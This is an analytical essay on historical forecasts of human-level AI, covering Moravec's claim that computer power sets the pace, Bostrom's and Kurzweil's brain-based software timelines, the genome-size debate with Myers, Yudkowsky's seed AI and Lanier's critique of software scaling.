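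In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body in a physics simulator. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest, calling the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

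Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded within weeks. The Transmitter reported that her team took a network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and trained it to move a simulated fly's body. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training, not the wiring. The experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model has copied a brain, though it doesn't reveal how Eon's fly worked.

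That September, an international team published the most complete fly map so far, which shows the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The map covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain to the body. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

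Within days, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensing to movement through the fly's own wiring. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track, made little use of what it saw, and could not play others.

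Mineault explained that the map records how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take, or the electrical properties of the cells. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying every synapse count by one constant, which they found by trial and error. It still reproduced some simple behaviours. Flies are a favourable case, though, because their wiring varies little from one animal to the next and largely determines what each circuit does, while much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

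## Moravec's argument that computer power sets the pace of AI

Moravec thought AI researchers could succeed without the shortcut Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for, which was to copy a brain without first understanding it. He blamed the researchers' slow progress mainly on weak computers, and expected better programs to follow as the machines improved. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes a version of this argument to him. The key premise is that once human-level processing power is cheap, the software will probably follow within two decades.

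Moravec had been making this case since he was a student at Stanford. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compared AI with flight. Inventors with weak engines struggled to get off the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly", and inventors could then refine the wings. He argued that a powerful computer would similarly let researchers try clumsy methods and improve the best of them, instead of searching for efficient ones that might not exist.

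Moravec's supervisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. He called "simply false" Moravec's claim that researchers already knew how to solve vision by brute force. If they did, he argued, they could demonstrate it slowly, since by Moravec's own figures Stanford's computer could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days.

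The test is evidence against the idea that the right programs already existed and lacked only speed. It is weaker evidence against the idea that slow machines kept people from finding those programs, since a researcher who waits two days for each result gets fewer than 200 a year.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 computers had been improving for half a century but AI had made little progress, which seemed to contradict Moravec's argument. He replied that AI researchers had not been getting faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because each group spent less and less on its machine. The table combines the figures in Moravec's 1998 paper with those in his book summary.

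| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
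| 1998 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

The military had paid for the early machines, but much of that funding disappeared after the Vietnam War. Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. Some labs tried to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. These took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

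Once the machines became faster after 1990, programs began to read print and transcribe speech. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

Moravec's full list of vision tasks shows how ability rose with computing power:

| Computing power | What a vision program can do |
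|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last entry is the sort of slow demonstration that McCarthy had asked for, since researchers had done the task at 10 MIPS in about an hour. The other figures are approximate. The paper cites the Navlab vehicles' long road trips as evidence for 100 MIPS, but Moravec later wrote in Scientific American that Navlab V crossed the United States in 1995 using a 25-MIPS laptop and drove itself more than 95% of the way.

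Faster machines also changed how people wrote software. At 1 MIPS, programmers got the best results by tuning everything by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many possibilities that nobody had time to set all its parameters, and it did better if it learned them from examples. The print-reading programs of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned whole typefaces. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. This is probably the best reason in Moravec's paper to expect software to lag only briefly behind hardware, because the computer was taking over some of the programmer's work.

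Bostrom used the 1-MIPS period to argue that AI's past failure was a poor guide to its future. He wrote that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s, because human-like performance needed at least 10¹⁴ operations per second and researchers had about 10⁶. In his view, their machines had the computing power of insects and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He argued that human-equivalent hardware was now approaching and would soon remove the cause of the failure.

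If the brain estimate is right, weak hardware was enough to explain the failure. But software may have been an obstacle too, and a failure that hardware fully explains gives no information about that. Bostrom's argument therefore removes a reason for pessimism about software without giving a reason for optimism. His reason for optimism came from progress in brain science.

### What the chess record can show

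Chess programs avoided the long stall and improved throughout the period because computer companies, which wanted the publicity, lent their best machines. The best program's rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, on a scale that put Kasparov above 2,800. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful scoring of positions and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

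Moravec's comparison of chess with other fields of AI is the closest thing in his case to a controlled experiment. Over the same decades, chess programmers had big computers and made steady progress, while researchers in fields with small computers did not. But chess also differed from the other fields in having exact rules and a clear measure of success, so programmers could tell at once whether a change had helped.

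Later experiments tried to separate the effects of hardware and software by running new chess programs on old hardware. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish would match Deep Blue on a desktop chip from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that it would reach a rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 computer. Better software could therefore have replaced the supercomputer, although nobody had that software in 1997. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the rating gains between 2013 and 2021 to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

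*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a similar split in other fields, with better algorithms contributing roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. In 1992, Moravec's own laboratory used "economies of scale and other tricks" to cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of a hundred. This programming improvement was equivalent to nearly seven years of hardware progress at his fastest doubling rate.

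Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described the link between hardware and AI performance as weak in many fields but not absent. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in intelligence, and new software often produced bigger jumps. But the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate completely, because some software ideas are useful only on large machines. Epoch AI later argued that computing power could therefore limit software progress, but called the evidence "shaky".

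Faster computers helped cause progress in AI, at least in chess and vision. But the record doesn't support the stronger claim in the abstract of Moravec's paper, that AI performance improves "at the same pace" as researchers' hardware.

### Hanson's two objections

Hanson had noticed this gap in March 1998, when he asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best-equipped researcher's, Moravec needed to show how powerful the best machines had been between 1960 and 1990, but he had mostly described typical ones.

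Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. He said that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, a lead of about seven years, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still have been worthwhile. Each remaining site would have had ten times its original computing power, a gain of a little over three years if power doubles annually.

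Moravec then conceded that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" in extreme cases, such as giving a few researchers 10¹⁴ operations per second overnight. He still thought that computing power was the limit under the conditions of the time.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved with faster machines. But many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processing power. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge about the world a program had been given. If they were right, Moravec had picked his evidence from the fields where his theory was most likely to hold.

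Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. Most human ability is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help people gather that knowledge faster. Moravec didn't answer directly, but agreed that bigger AI systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. This concedes much of the objection, since it makes knowledge a separate requirement that takes work to meet.

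Duch raised a related doubt in April. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and little had come of it. He thought an intelligent machine needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller, and AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the human brain's power. This is a strong argument that the old machines had too little computing power, but it doesn't explain how to program a machine that has enough.

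### A model of researchers and computers

The small model that Moravec sent Hanson on 28 March was meant to make his intuition clearer. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a workstation that costs the same. Getting from 100 MIPS to the 10⁸ MIPS needed for human-level AI takes 20 annual doublings, which Moravec counted as year 20. (Strictly, 20 doublings from year 1 end in year 21.)

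He then reduced the number of researchers and shared the same $100 million of computing among those who were left. The date becomes:

year = 20 − log₂(1,000 ÷ number of researchers)

The first three columns below are Moravec's. The last multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

| Researchers | Computing power each | Hardware ready | Total work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | Year 20 | 20,000 researcher-years |
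| 500 | 2 × baseline | Year 19 | 9,500 researcher-years |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | Year 17 | 2,125 researcher-years |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | Year 14 | 140 researcher-years |

By the time their hardware is ready, the ten researchers have done less than 1% as much work as the thousand, so Moravec doubted that they could succeed. He wrote that many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

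The model therefore predicts only when the hardware will be available. In each case, the AI software will be ready by then only if researchers have made the necessary discoveries. Whether they will is the point in dispute, and the model does not settle it.

Hanson replied the same day that the model was only a start. It needed the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He said it would be even better to have what economists call a production function, a rule that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. Such a rule could be used to find the best research plan and to exclude absurd ones that the model allows. For example, if adding people never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware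 became cheap, because a million researchers could complete 20,000 researcher-years in about a week.

In practice, adding researchers doesn't shorten the work proportionally, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sandberg suspected in 2010 that 10,000 people working for one year could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. If so, the software might take a long time even with plenty of researchers and hardware. Economists and AI forecasters have since tried to estimate the rule Hanson asked for, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes their continuing disagreement to flawed data and models.

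### Evolving the software through robots

Moravec thought the number of trials was manageable because evolution had produced human intelligence by trial and error in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", by his count, and engineers had already repeated much of the work. Evolution had also proceeded in small steps, each useful to the animal. In his essay for Edge, he estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while computers were improving some 10 million times as fast. He thought engineers could follow a similar route, and wrote that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

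He expected a robot industry to run the trials. An ordinary computer can leave the hard parts of a task to its user, such as getting information from the physical world, but a robot has to do them itself. Customers would do the selecting. Buyers of industrial robots, Moravec found, wanted six months of work without a serious problem. They rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Each improvement would bring in more sales and pay for the next one, through four generations:

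| Animal equivalent | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Does almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from signals of success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of things and people |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | Reasons and generalises |

This proposal addresses how to get the software and where the knowledge that Hanson asked about might come from, but it relies on much more than faster chips. Moravec expected the third generation's simulations alone to require thousands of programmers, and the fourth generation would get its reasoning from descendants of the programs he had criticised other researchers for relying on.

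Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, named Moravec among those whose appeal to evolution had overlooked a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone asking how easily it evolves would live on one of those planets, so human existence alone can't show that evolving intelligence is easy. Moravec had pointed out in his 1976 essay that octopuses and crows became clever independently of mammals. This partly answers the objection, because humans would exist whether or not it had happened. Those cases suggest that evolution can readily reach the level of a crow, but they leave open how hard the remaining steps to human intelligence were.

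Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution by brute force. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, so Moravec's 10¹⁸ experiments can cover only a small part of evolution's trials. Simulating a billion years of all animals' nervous systems would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS if the simulation had to finish within a year. (Their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ for the low end.) The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. This doesn't refute Moravec's plan, since his robot makers would not be simulating evolution, but it means his confidence rested on how much better engineers would be than blind evolution, which nobody had measured.

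Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once computers had enough power to match the whole brain, because brains must then have some ability that computers lack. His argument could be tested much sooner on simpler skills. In 1999, he wrote that robots able to find their way reliably through unfamiliar places were less than a decade away. By 2008 such robots were still not common, although ordinary laptops had ten times the computing power he had originally thought sufficient. He had by then raised the requirement. He may have been right to raise it, but a lack of good software would also explain the delay.

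## Forecasting the software from brain research

Moravec expected programmers to find the software as their machines got faster, so he gave it no separate date. Bostrom and Kurzweil treated software as a separate problem. Both hoped to solve it by learning how the brain works and building a machine on the same principles, without necessarily copying any particular brain. To predict when the software would arrive, they had to guess how fast brain science would advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who posted on the Extropians list, wanted to write a program that could improve its own code, without basing it on the brain.

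### Bostrom's learning machine

CYC was a huge database of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering for over a decade. Bostrom doubted that it would convince any sceptic that superintelligence was coming soon. He preferred a machine that learned as a child does, from the people and objects around it. It would need fast hardware, sensory input, learning rules and a suitable starting structure. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply the input.

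The learning rules were harder. Engineers trained most artificial neural networks with backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections accordingly. Bostrom thought this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. The method also requires a measure of how far each output neuron was from the right answer, which he thought was available only for narrow, well-defined tasks. Brains also do not seem to learn this way.

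Bostrom found Hebbian learning more promising. A connection grows stronger when the neurons it links are active together, so nobody has to supply correct answers. He admitted that no one had shown how this could account for everything people learn, and he expected that it would have to be combined with learning by reward and perhaps with other rules still to be discovered. But he thought the brain probably used very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them.

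He was wrong about backpropagation. Engineers later used it to train networks with many billions of connections, and they got around the shortage of correct answers to train on by having networks predict the next word of existing text. He assumed that neuroscience first had to supply a better learning rule, which made the software look harder to build than it was.

### The flexible cortex

Bostrom considered the starting structure a more serious problem. A newborn's brain is not blank. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, programmers might have to work out each one and code it by hand. Bostrom argued that the cortex is much more flexible than that, and gave several kinds of evidence:

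- In a 1988 study, researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. It became sensitive to visual features.
- A 1997 study found that people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch.
- When a child suffers cortical damage early enough, other areas can often take over the lost functions, even if the damage is extensive.
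- The layers, cells and circuits of the cortex look much the same from one region to another, and even from one species to another.

He concluded that the specialised areas of an adult cortex come mostly from experience, so programmers might need to know very little about its inborn design.

He also discussed evidence against this view. Some older parts of the brain have no substitute. People who lose the hippocampus, for example, can no longer form memories of new facts or events. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom described an experiment in which one dolphin learned to work a mechanism that released fish into both halves of a divided pool. Researchers then moved it to the other half and put a second dolphin beside the mechanism. On average, the second dolphin took as long to learn the mechanism as the first, which had apparently not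 communicated how to use it.

Bostrom thought a fairly simple change, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, might explain the difference between humans and whales. He argued that humans had surpassed their ape-like ancestors too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed content to the new parts of the brain.

The ferret and Braille studies are good evidence that one kind of tissue can learn very different tasks, but they don't show how it learns. A simple mechanism can still take decades to discover, so evidence of simplicity is little help in predicting when someone will discover it. The whales are a further difficulty because they suggest that a large, flexible cortex is not enough, and Bostrom could only guess what else was needed.

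### The 2012 guess and the postscripts

Bostrom's "wild guess" was that the brain science would take fifteen years, until 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, in 1982, and that researchers would soon have better tools, including electrodes that could record from many neurons at once, drugs that acted on specific receptors, and improved scanners. This evidence is a reason to expect fast progress, but nobody can calculate a completion date from it without knowing how much of the work was already done.

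Bostrom's date of 2012 implies a software lag only on his low estimate of the brain's computing power. On that estimate, the best supercomputer would be fast enough in 2004 to 2008, four to eight years before the science was ready. On his high estimate, the science would be ready three to twelve years before the hardware. His paper is not quite consistent about the date. In discussing the low estimate, he wrote that the necessary knowledge might be available by 2004 to 2008 and referred readers to his section on software, where the only date is 2012.

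The four postscripts Bostrom added between October 1998 and March 2008 show that the hardware forecast was easier to check than the software forecast. In August 2000, he could compare IBM's plans with his own projections, but he noted that software progress was "more difficult to quantify". In October 2005, he reported that the fastest supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops. This exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain and fell within the period Bostrom had forecast. He had no equivalent figure for software. He wrote that neuroscience was advancing quickly, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

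In the March 2008 postscript, where he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, he saw more interest in general AI but still no major breakthrough. He neither repeated nor withdrew the 2012 date. The lack of a breakthrough did not refute that date, since he had not expected the brain science to be ready before then. But he could not have said whether the research was on schedule, because he had never specified what researchers should know by 2000 or 2005.

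### Kurzweil's ten-year lag

Kurzweil also called human-equivalent hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to Lanier's manifesto, he corrected Lanier for saying he expected a turning point in about 2020. He wrote that $1,000 would buy the hardware by 2020, but that the software would take about ten years longer, until around 2030. He often gave these dates as 2019 and 2029.

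In his talk on the Singularity, published by Edge, Kurzweil predicted a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of every region "within 30 years", or by about 2031. He also said that in the 1980s he had expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and that his view had basically not changed.

To forecast the software, Kurzweil pointed to several trends that he expected to come together by about 2030. He had no formula for it like the one he used for computer prices.

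| Trend | What Kurzweil reported in 2001 | What he expected from it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scanning | Finer detail with each generation of scanner | Images of every connection |
| Miniaturisation | Technology shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension per decade | Scanning robots the size of blood cells, by about 2030 |
| Artificial neurons | Working copies of single neurons, then tens, hundreds and thousands | Models of every brain region |
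| Computing power | Power per dollar doubling every year | Cheap machines to run the models |

Billions of these robots, or nanobots, were to travel through the brain's capillaries and record each neuron from close up. At the rate in the table, technology would shrink about 150-fold in each dimension between 2001 and 2030. A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres across. For a scanner to be that small by 2030, a working version would already have had to measure about 1.2 millimetres in 2001, or slightly more if the shrinking sped up as Kurzweil expected. The trend describes only the size of components, so it does not show that anyone could build a robot that swims, scans and communicates.

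The number of neurons copied would also have had to double roughly every 13 or 14 months to go from a few thousand to 100 billion in 29 years. Kurzweil did not report how long the earlier steps had taken, so readers could not tell whether that rate was realistic.

Scanning a dead brain was closer to being practical. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, which Kurzweil described as very close to what was needed. Six years later, the Oxford workshop on brain emulation settled on 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. That is 40 times finer than 200 nanometres in two directions and 4 times finer in the third, giving 6,400 times as many data points for the same volume. The workshop had the stricter goal of copying an individual brain, but even a general wiring diagram requires tracing the thinnest fibres.

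### Why a sharper scan is not an explanation

Kurzweil's date depends on researchers understanding the brain soon after they scan it. He wrote that reverse engineering of the brain (working out its methods from its structure) was "only slightly behind" the availability of data. He expected the nanobots in about 2030, the same year as the software, so his schedule left almost no time to interpret their data.

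A brain scan shows which cells are present and how they connect, but not necessarily how strong the connections are, as with the fly wiring diagrams of the 2020s. To write a program, researchers also need to know how the connections change with experience and what the whole circuit computes, and higher resolution helps much less with those questions.

Kurzweil (2000) distinguished understanding a brain from copying a scan of one, as in whole brain emulation. He imagined someone copying his own brain in 2035, but for the 2029 software he had in mind machines built from an understanding of each brain region.

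Kurzweil's best evidence was a model of hearing. Lloyd Watts had used studies of particular neurons and their connections to write a program that could locate and identify sounds in real time, using five parallel pathways like those in the brain. Kurzweil also described an experiment in San Diego in which researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network behaved like a fully biological one.

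Both show that brain data can lead to working models. But hearing is a favourable case, because researchers can control the sounds that go in and already know that the system has to locate their sources. For a region involved in planning or humour, they would first have to discover what it does. Kurzweil said that detailed models existed for several dozen regions, and elsewhere he put the total number of regions in the hundreds. The number of regions modelled could have served as a rough measure of progress, but he gave no earlier count to show how fast it was growing, and the remaining regions were probably harder to model.

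The human genome project was his favourite precedent. Critics had calculated that it would take thousands of years at its initial speed, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. It is a good precedent for scanning, since both involve collecting a known amount of data with improving machines. But it also shows that researchers can collect data long before they understand it, since they still had to find out what most of the genes did after they had read the genome.

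Other experts expected a much longer wait. According to AI Impacts, a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain. In a poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of respondents thought that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than 50 years. Both surveys were small and informal, and the respondents had no better way than Kurzweil to measure the remaining work.

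### The genome as a measure of program size

One objection to all these dates was that software as complex as a brain might be too big for anyone to write. Kurzweil answered it by measuring the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil usually rounded this to 800 million. Much of the genome consists of repeated sequences, one of which occurs hundreds of thousands of times, so compression shortens it considerably. His figures for the compressed size varied. The last row comes from a press report of a 2010 talk, which Myers quoted in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* to attack it.

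| Source | Whole genome | After compression | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 essay | About 1 billion bytes | About 100 million bytes | – |
| *One Half an Argument* | 800 million bytes | 23 million bytes | – |
| Talk in 2010 | 800 million bytes | 50 million bytes | 25 million bytes |

Kurzweil compared the results to the size of Microsoft Word. At 25 bytes per line, the last figure corresponds to a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. He had co-written one of the studies behind Bostrom's case for a flexible cortex. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's arguments both support the conclusion that the brain's starting design is compact.

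Kurzweil wrote in Edge that describing an adult brain's connections alone would take about a million times as much data as the genome contains. He explained that the genome specifies processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. A programmer would have to write only those processes, and the machine would learn the rest.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) traces Kurzweil's dispute with PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, to a press summary of Kurzweil's talk at that year's Singularity Summit. Myers objected that the brain's design is not in the genome, writing that "the genome is not the program; it's the data." He argued that genes specify molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them. The brain then develops through interactions among billions of cells and their surroundings,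 and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of these interactions.

He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth, and said that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. Three base pairs specify each amino acid, so the full sequence takes 138 bytes, and it may not compress much because most of the genome's repetition lies outside such genes. His main point holds at either size. RHEB's effect depends on how it interacts with several other proteins, which researchers had to discover by experiment. The genome can specify the protein in 138 bytes because the cell already supplies the necessary chemistry, but a programmer simulating the brain's development would have to write instructions for that chemistry too.

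Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome, and that he had expected the reverse engineering to take two decades, not the one decade given in the press report. He said he had used the genome only to make an argument about size, in answer to people who thought a brain would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, was not persuaded. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that all the software it runs must be small.

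That comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who had said for years that experience adds most of the information in a brain. But his argument has a gap, because the genome is only a short recipe for growing a brain out of living cells. It does not contain the program Kurzweil wanted, which would do the brain's job without growing one. That program might be shorter than the genome or much longer.

Even if the software is short, its length doesn't show how long it will take to write. Myers made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's date of 2029. He argued that Kurzweil had not estimated how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning it, so "exponential growth" could have justified a forecast of five years or fifty. This is the strongest criticism of that date, and it also applies to Bostrom's date of 2012.

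### Yudkowsky's self-improving program

Yudkowsky's alternative was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each version would be better at designing the next, until the program surpassed its makers. Bostrom also expected AI to help build better AI, but mainly after it had reached human level, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to use self-improvement to reach that level. He posted a half-finished design, *Coding A Transhuman AI*, in September 1998 and a new version in May 2000.

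In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the starting program would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding", and rejected the idea that a few principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He proposed an open-source project that would begin with useful tools for programmers, such as an intelligent debugger. These would attract companies and volunteers, whose improvements would feed back into the AI. After the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he decided that a small private team might manage without these companies and volunteers.

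The plan's target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky specified that this was "not the most likely date". He feared that nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, would produce weapons capable of wiping out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. He therefore based this deadline on when he expected the weapons rather than on how long the programming would take.

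By 2001, Yudkowsky had also forecast that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The team built no such system. The essay, which deliberately collects his less successful predictions, also notes that he used the genome argument in a 2008 debate with Hanson. He said that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, and gave this as a reason to think that a small team could program a general AI.

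Yudkowsky had even less to extrapolate from in self-improvement than Kurzweil had in brain science. The best existing example he could name was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design, and he did not estimate how far it was from a working seed AI. In *Seed AI milestones*, he distinguished ordinary learning, which changes what a program knows, from a program's deliberate changes to its own source code. He warned that earlier cases of improvement had relied on an outside process that was already powerful, so they did not show that a program improving itself would make even exponential progress in its early stages.

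## The argument that software would lag behind hardware

Kurzweil expected the software about ten years after the hardware. Jaron Lanier saw no reason to expect it at all unless programmers had new ideas that nobody could yet foresee. In *One Half a Manifesto*, he largely accepted the hardware forecast. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, which is what 20 doublings of 18 months each would give. But he objected to the belief that software would improve along with the speed of the machines.

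### Why large programs disappoint

Lanier called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that people could not write much better software as computers got much faster. Software seemed to him to follow a reverse Moore's law, becoming slower and more bloated until it used up whatever the new hardware offered. He conceded that this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks.

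His main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 the indexing took an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, and the program had to run overnight. He gave several reasons why this happens:

- Many algorithms need much more than twice the computation when the problem doubles in size.
- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck.
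- Software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". The larger a program gets, the more old code it contains, and the more small incompatibilities its programmers have to fix.
- Making life easier for future programmers takes time, and fast-improving hardware pushes companies to revise their products too quickly to allow it.

Better methods might cure the trouble with software if it came only from human error, but Lanier suspected that it might be intrinsic. He wrote that if the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil were at all credible, whether it was intrinsic was the most important question about the future of mankind. He drew an analogy with biology, where germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In every system he knew of, the parts that could change fast could not change very much. He therefore doubted that anyone could run a neural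 network on an old operating system and wait for it to become clever enough to rewrite that system. Programmers had also spent over a decade trying to evolve programs by Darwinian selection, with some impressive isolated results but no improvement in software generally.

Lanier's point about algorithms is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that the computation many problems require rises more steeply than Moore's law, but Moore's law describes growth over time, while the computation grows with the size of the problem. If the computation grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time. The manageable size therefore still grows exponentially over the years, at half the rate. Faster hardware achieves little only when the computation grows exponentially with the problem's size. If each extra item doubles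 the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time.

The laptop example has a similar weakness, because Lanier did not say how many more files he had. If the new disk held a hundred times as much and the job took ten times as long, the program was working ten times as fast.

His point about brittleness is harder to answer, because a faster processor makes a program reach a failure sooner but does not prevent it when the programmers did not foresee the situation that causes it.

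### Kurzweil's reply

Eugene Leitl copied the essay to the Extropians list on 29 September in *Lanier's losing his edge?* (2000) and invited other members to "deconstruct at leisure". He thought Lanier was "not stupid" and had made several points, but disliked the general tone. He wrote that he had already found several non sequiturs and would deal with them when he had time.

Kurzweil (2001) replied in full the following July. In *One Half of an Argument*, he accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's term for specialists being so absorbed in current difficulties that they underrate where their field is going. He denied that complex software must be brittle. He said programs already landed aircraft and monitored critical-care patients with very few breakdowns, and he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. These examples refute the idea that all complex software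 is unreliable, but landing an aircraft is a narrow task that engineers can specify and test far more thoroughly than they could test general intelligence.

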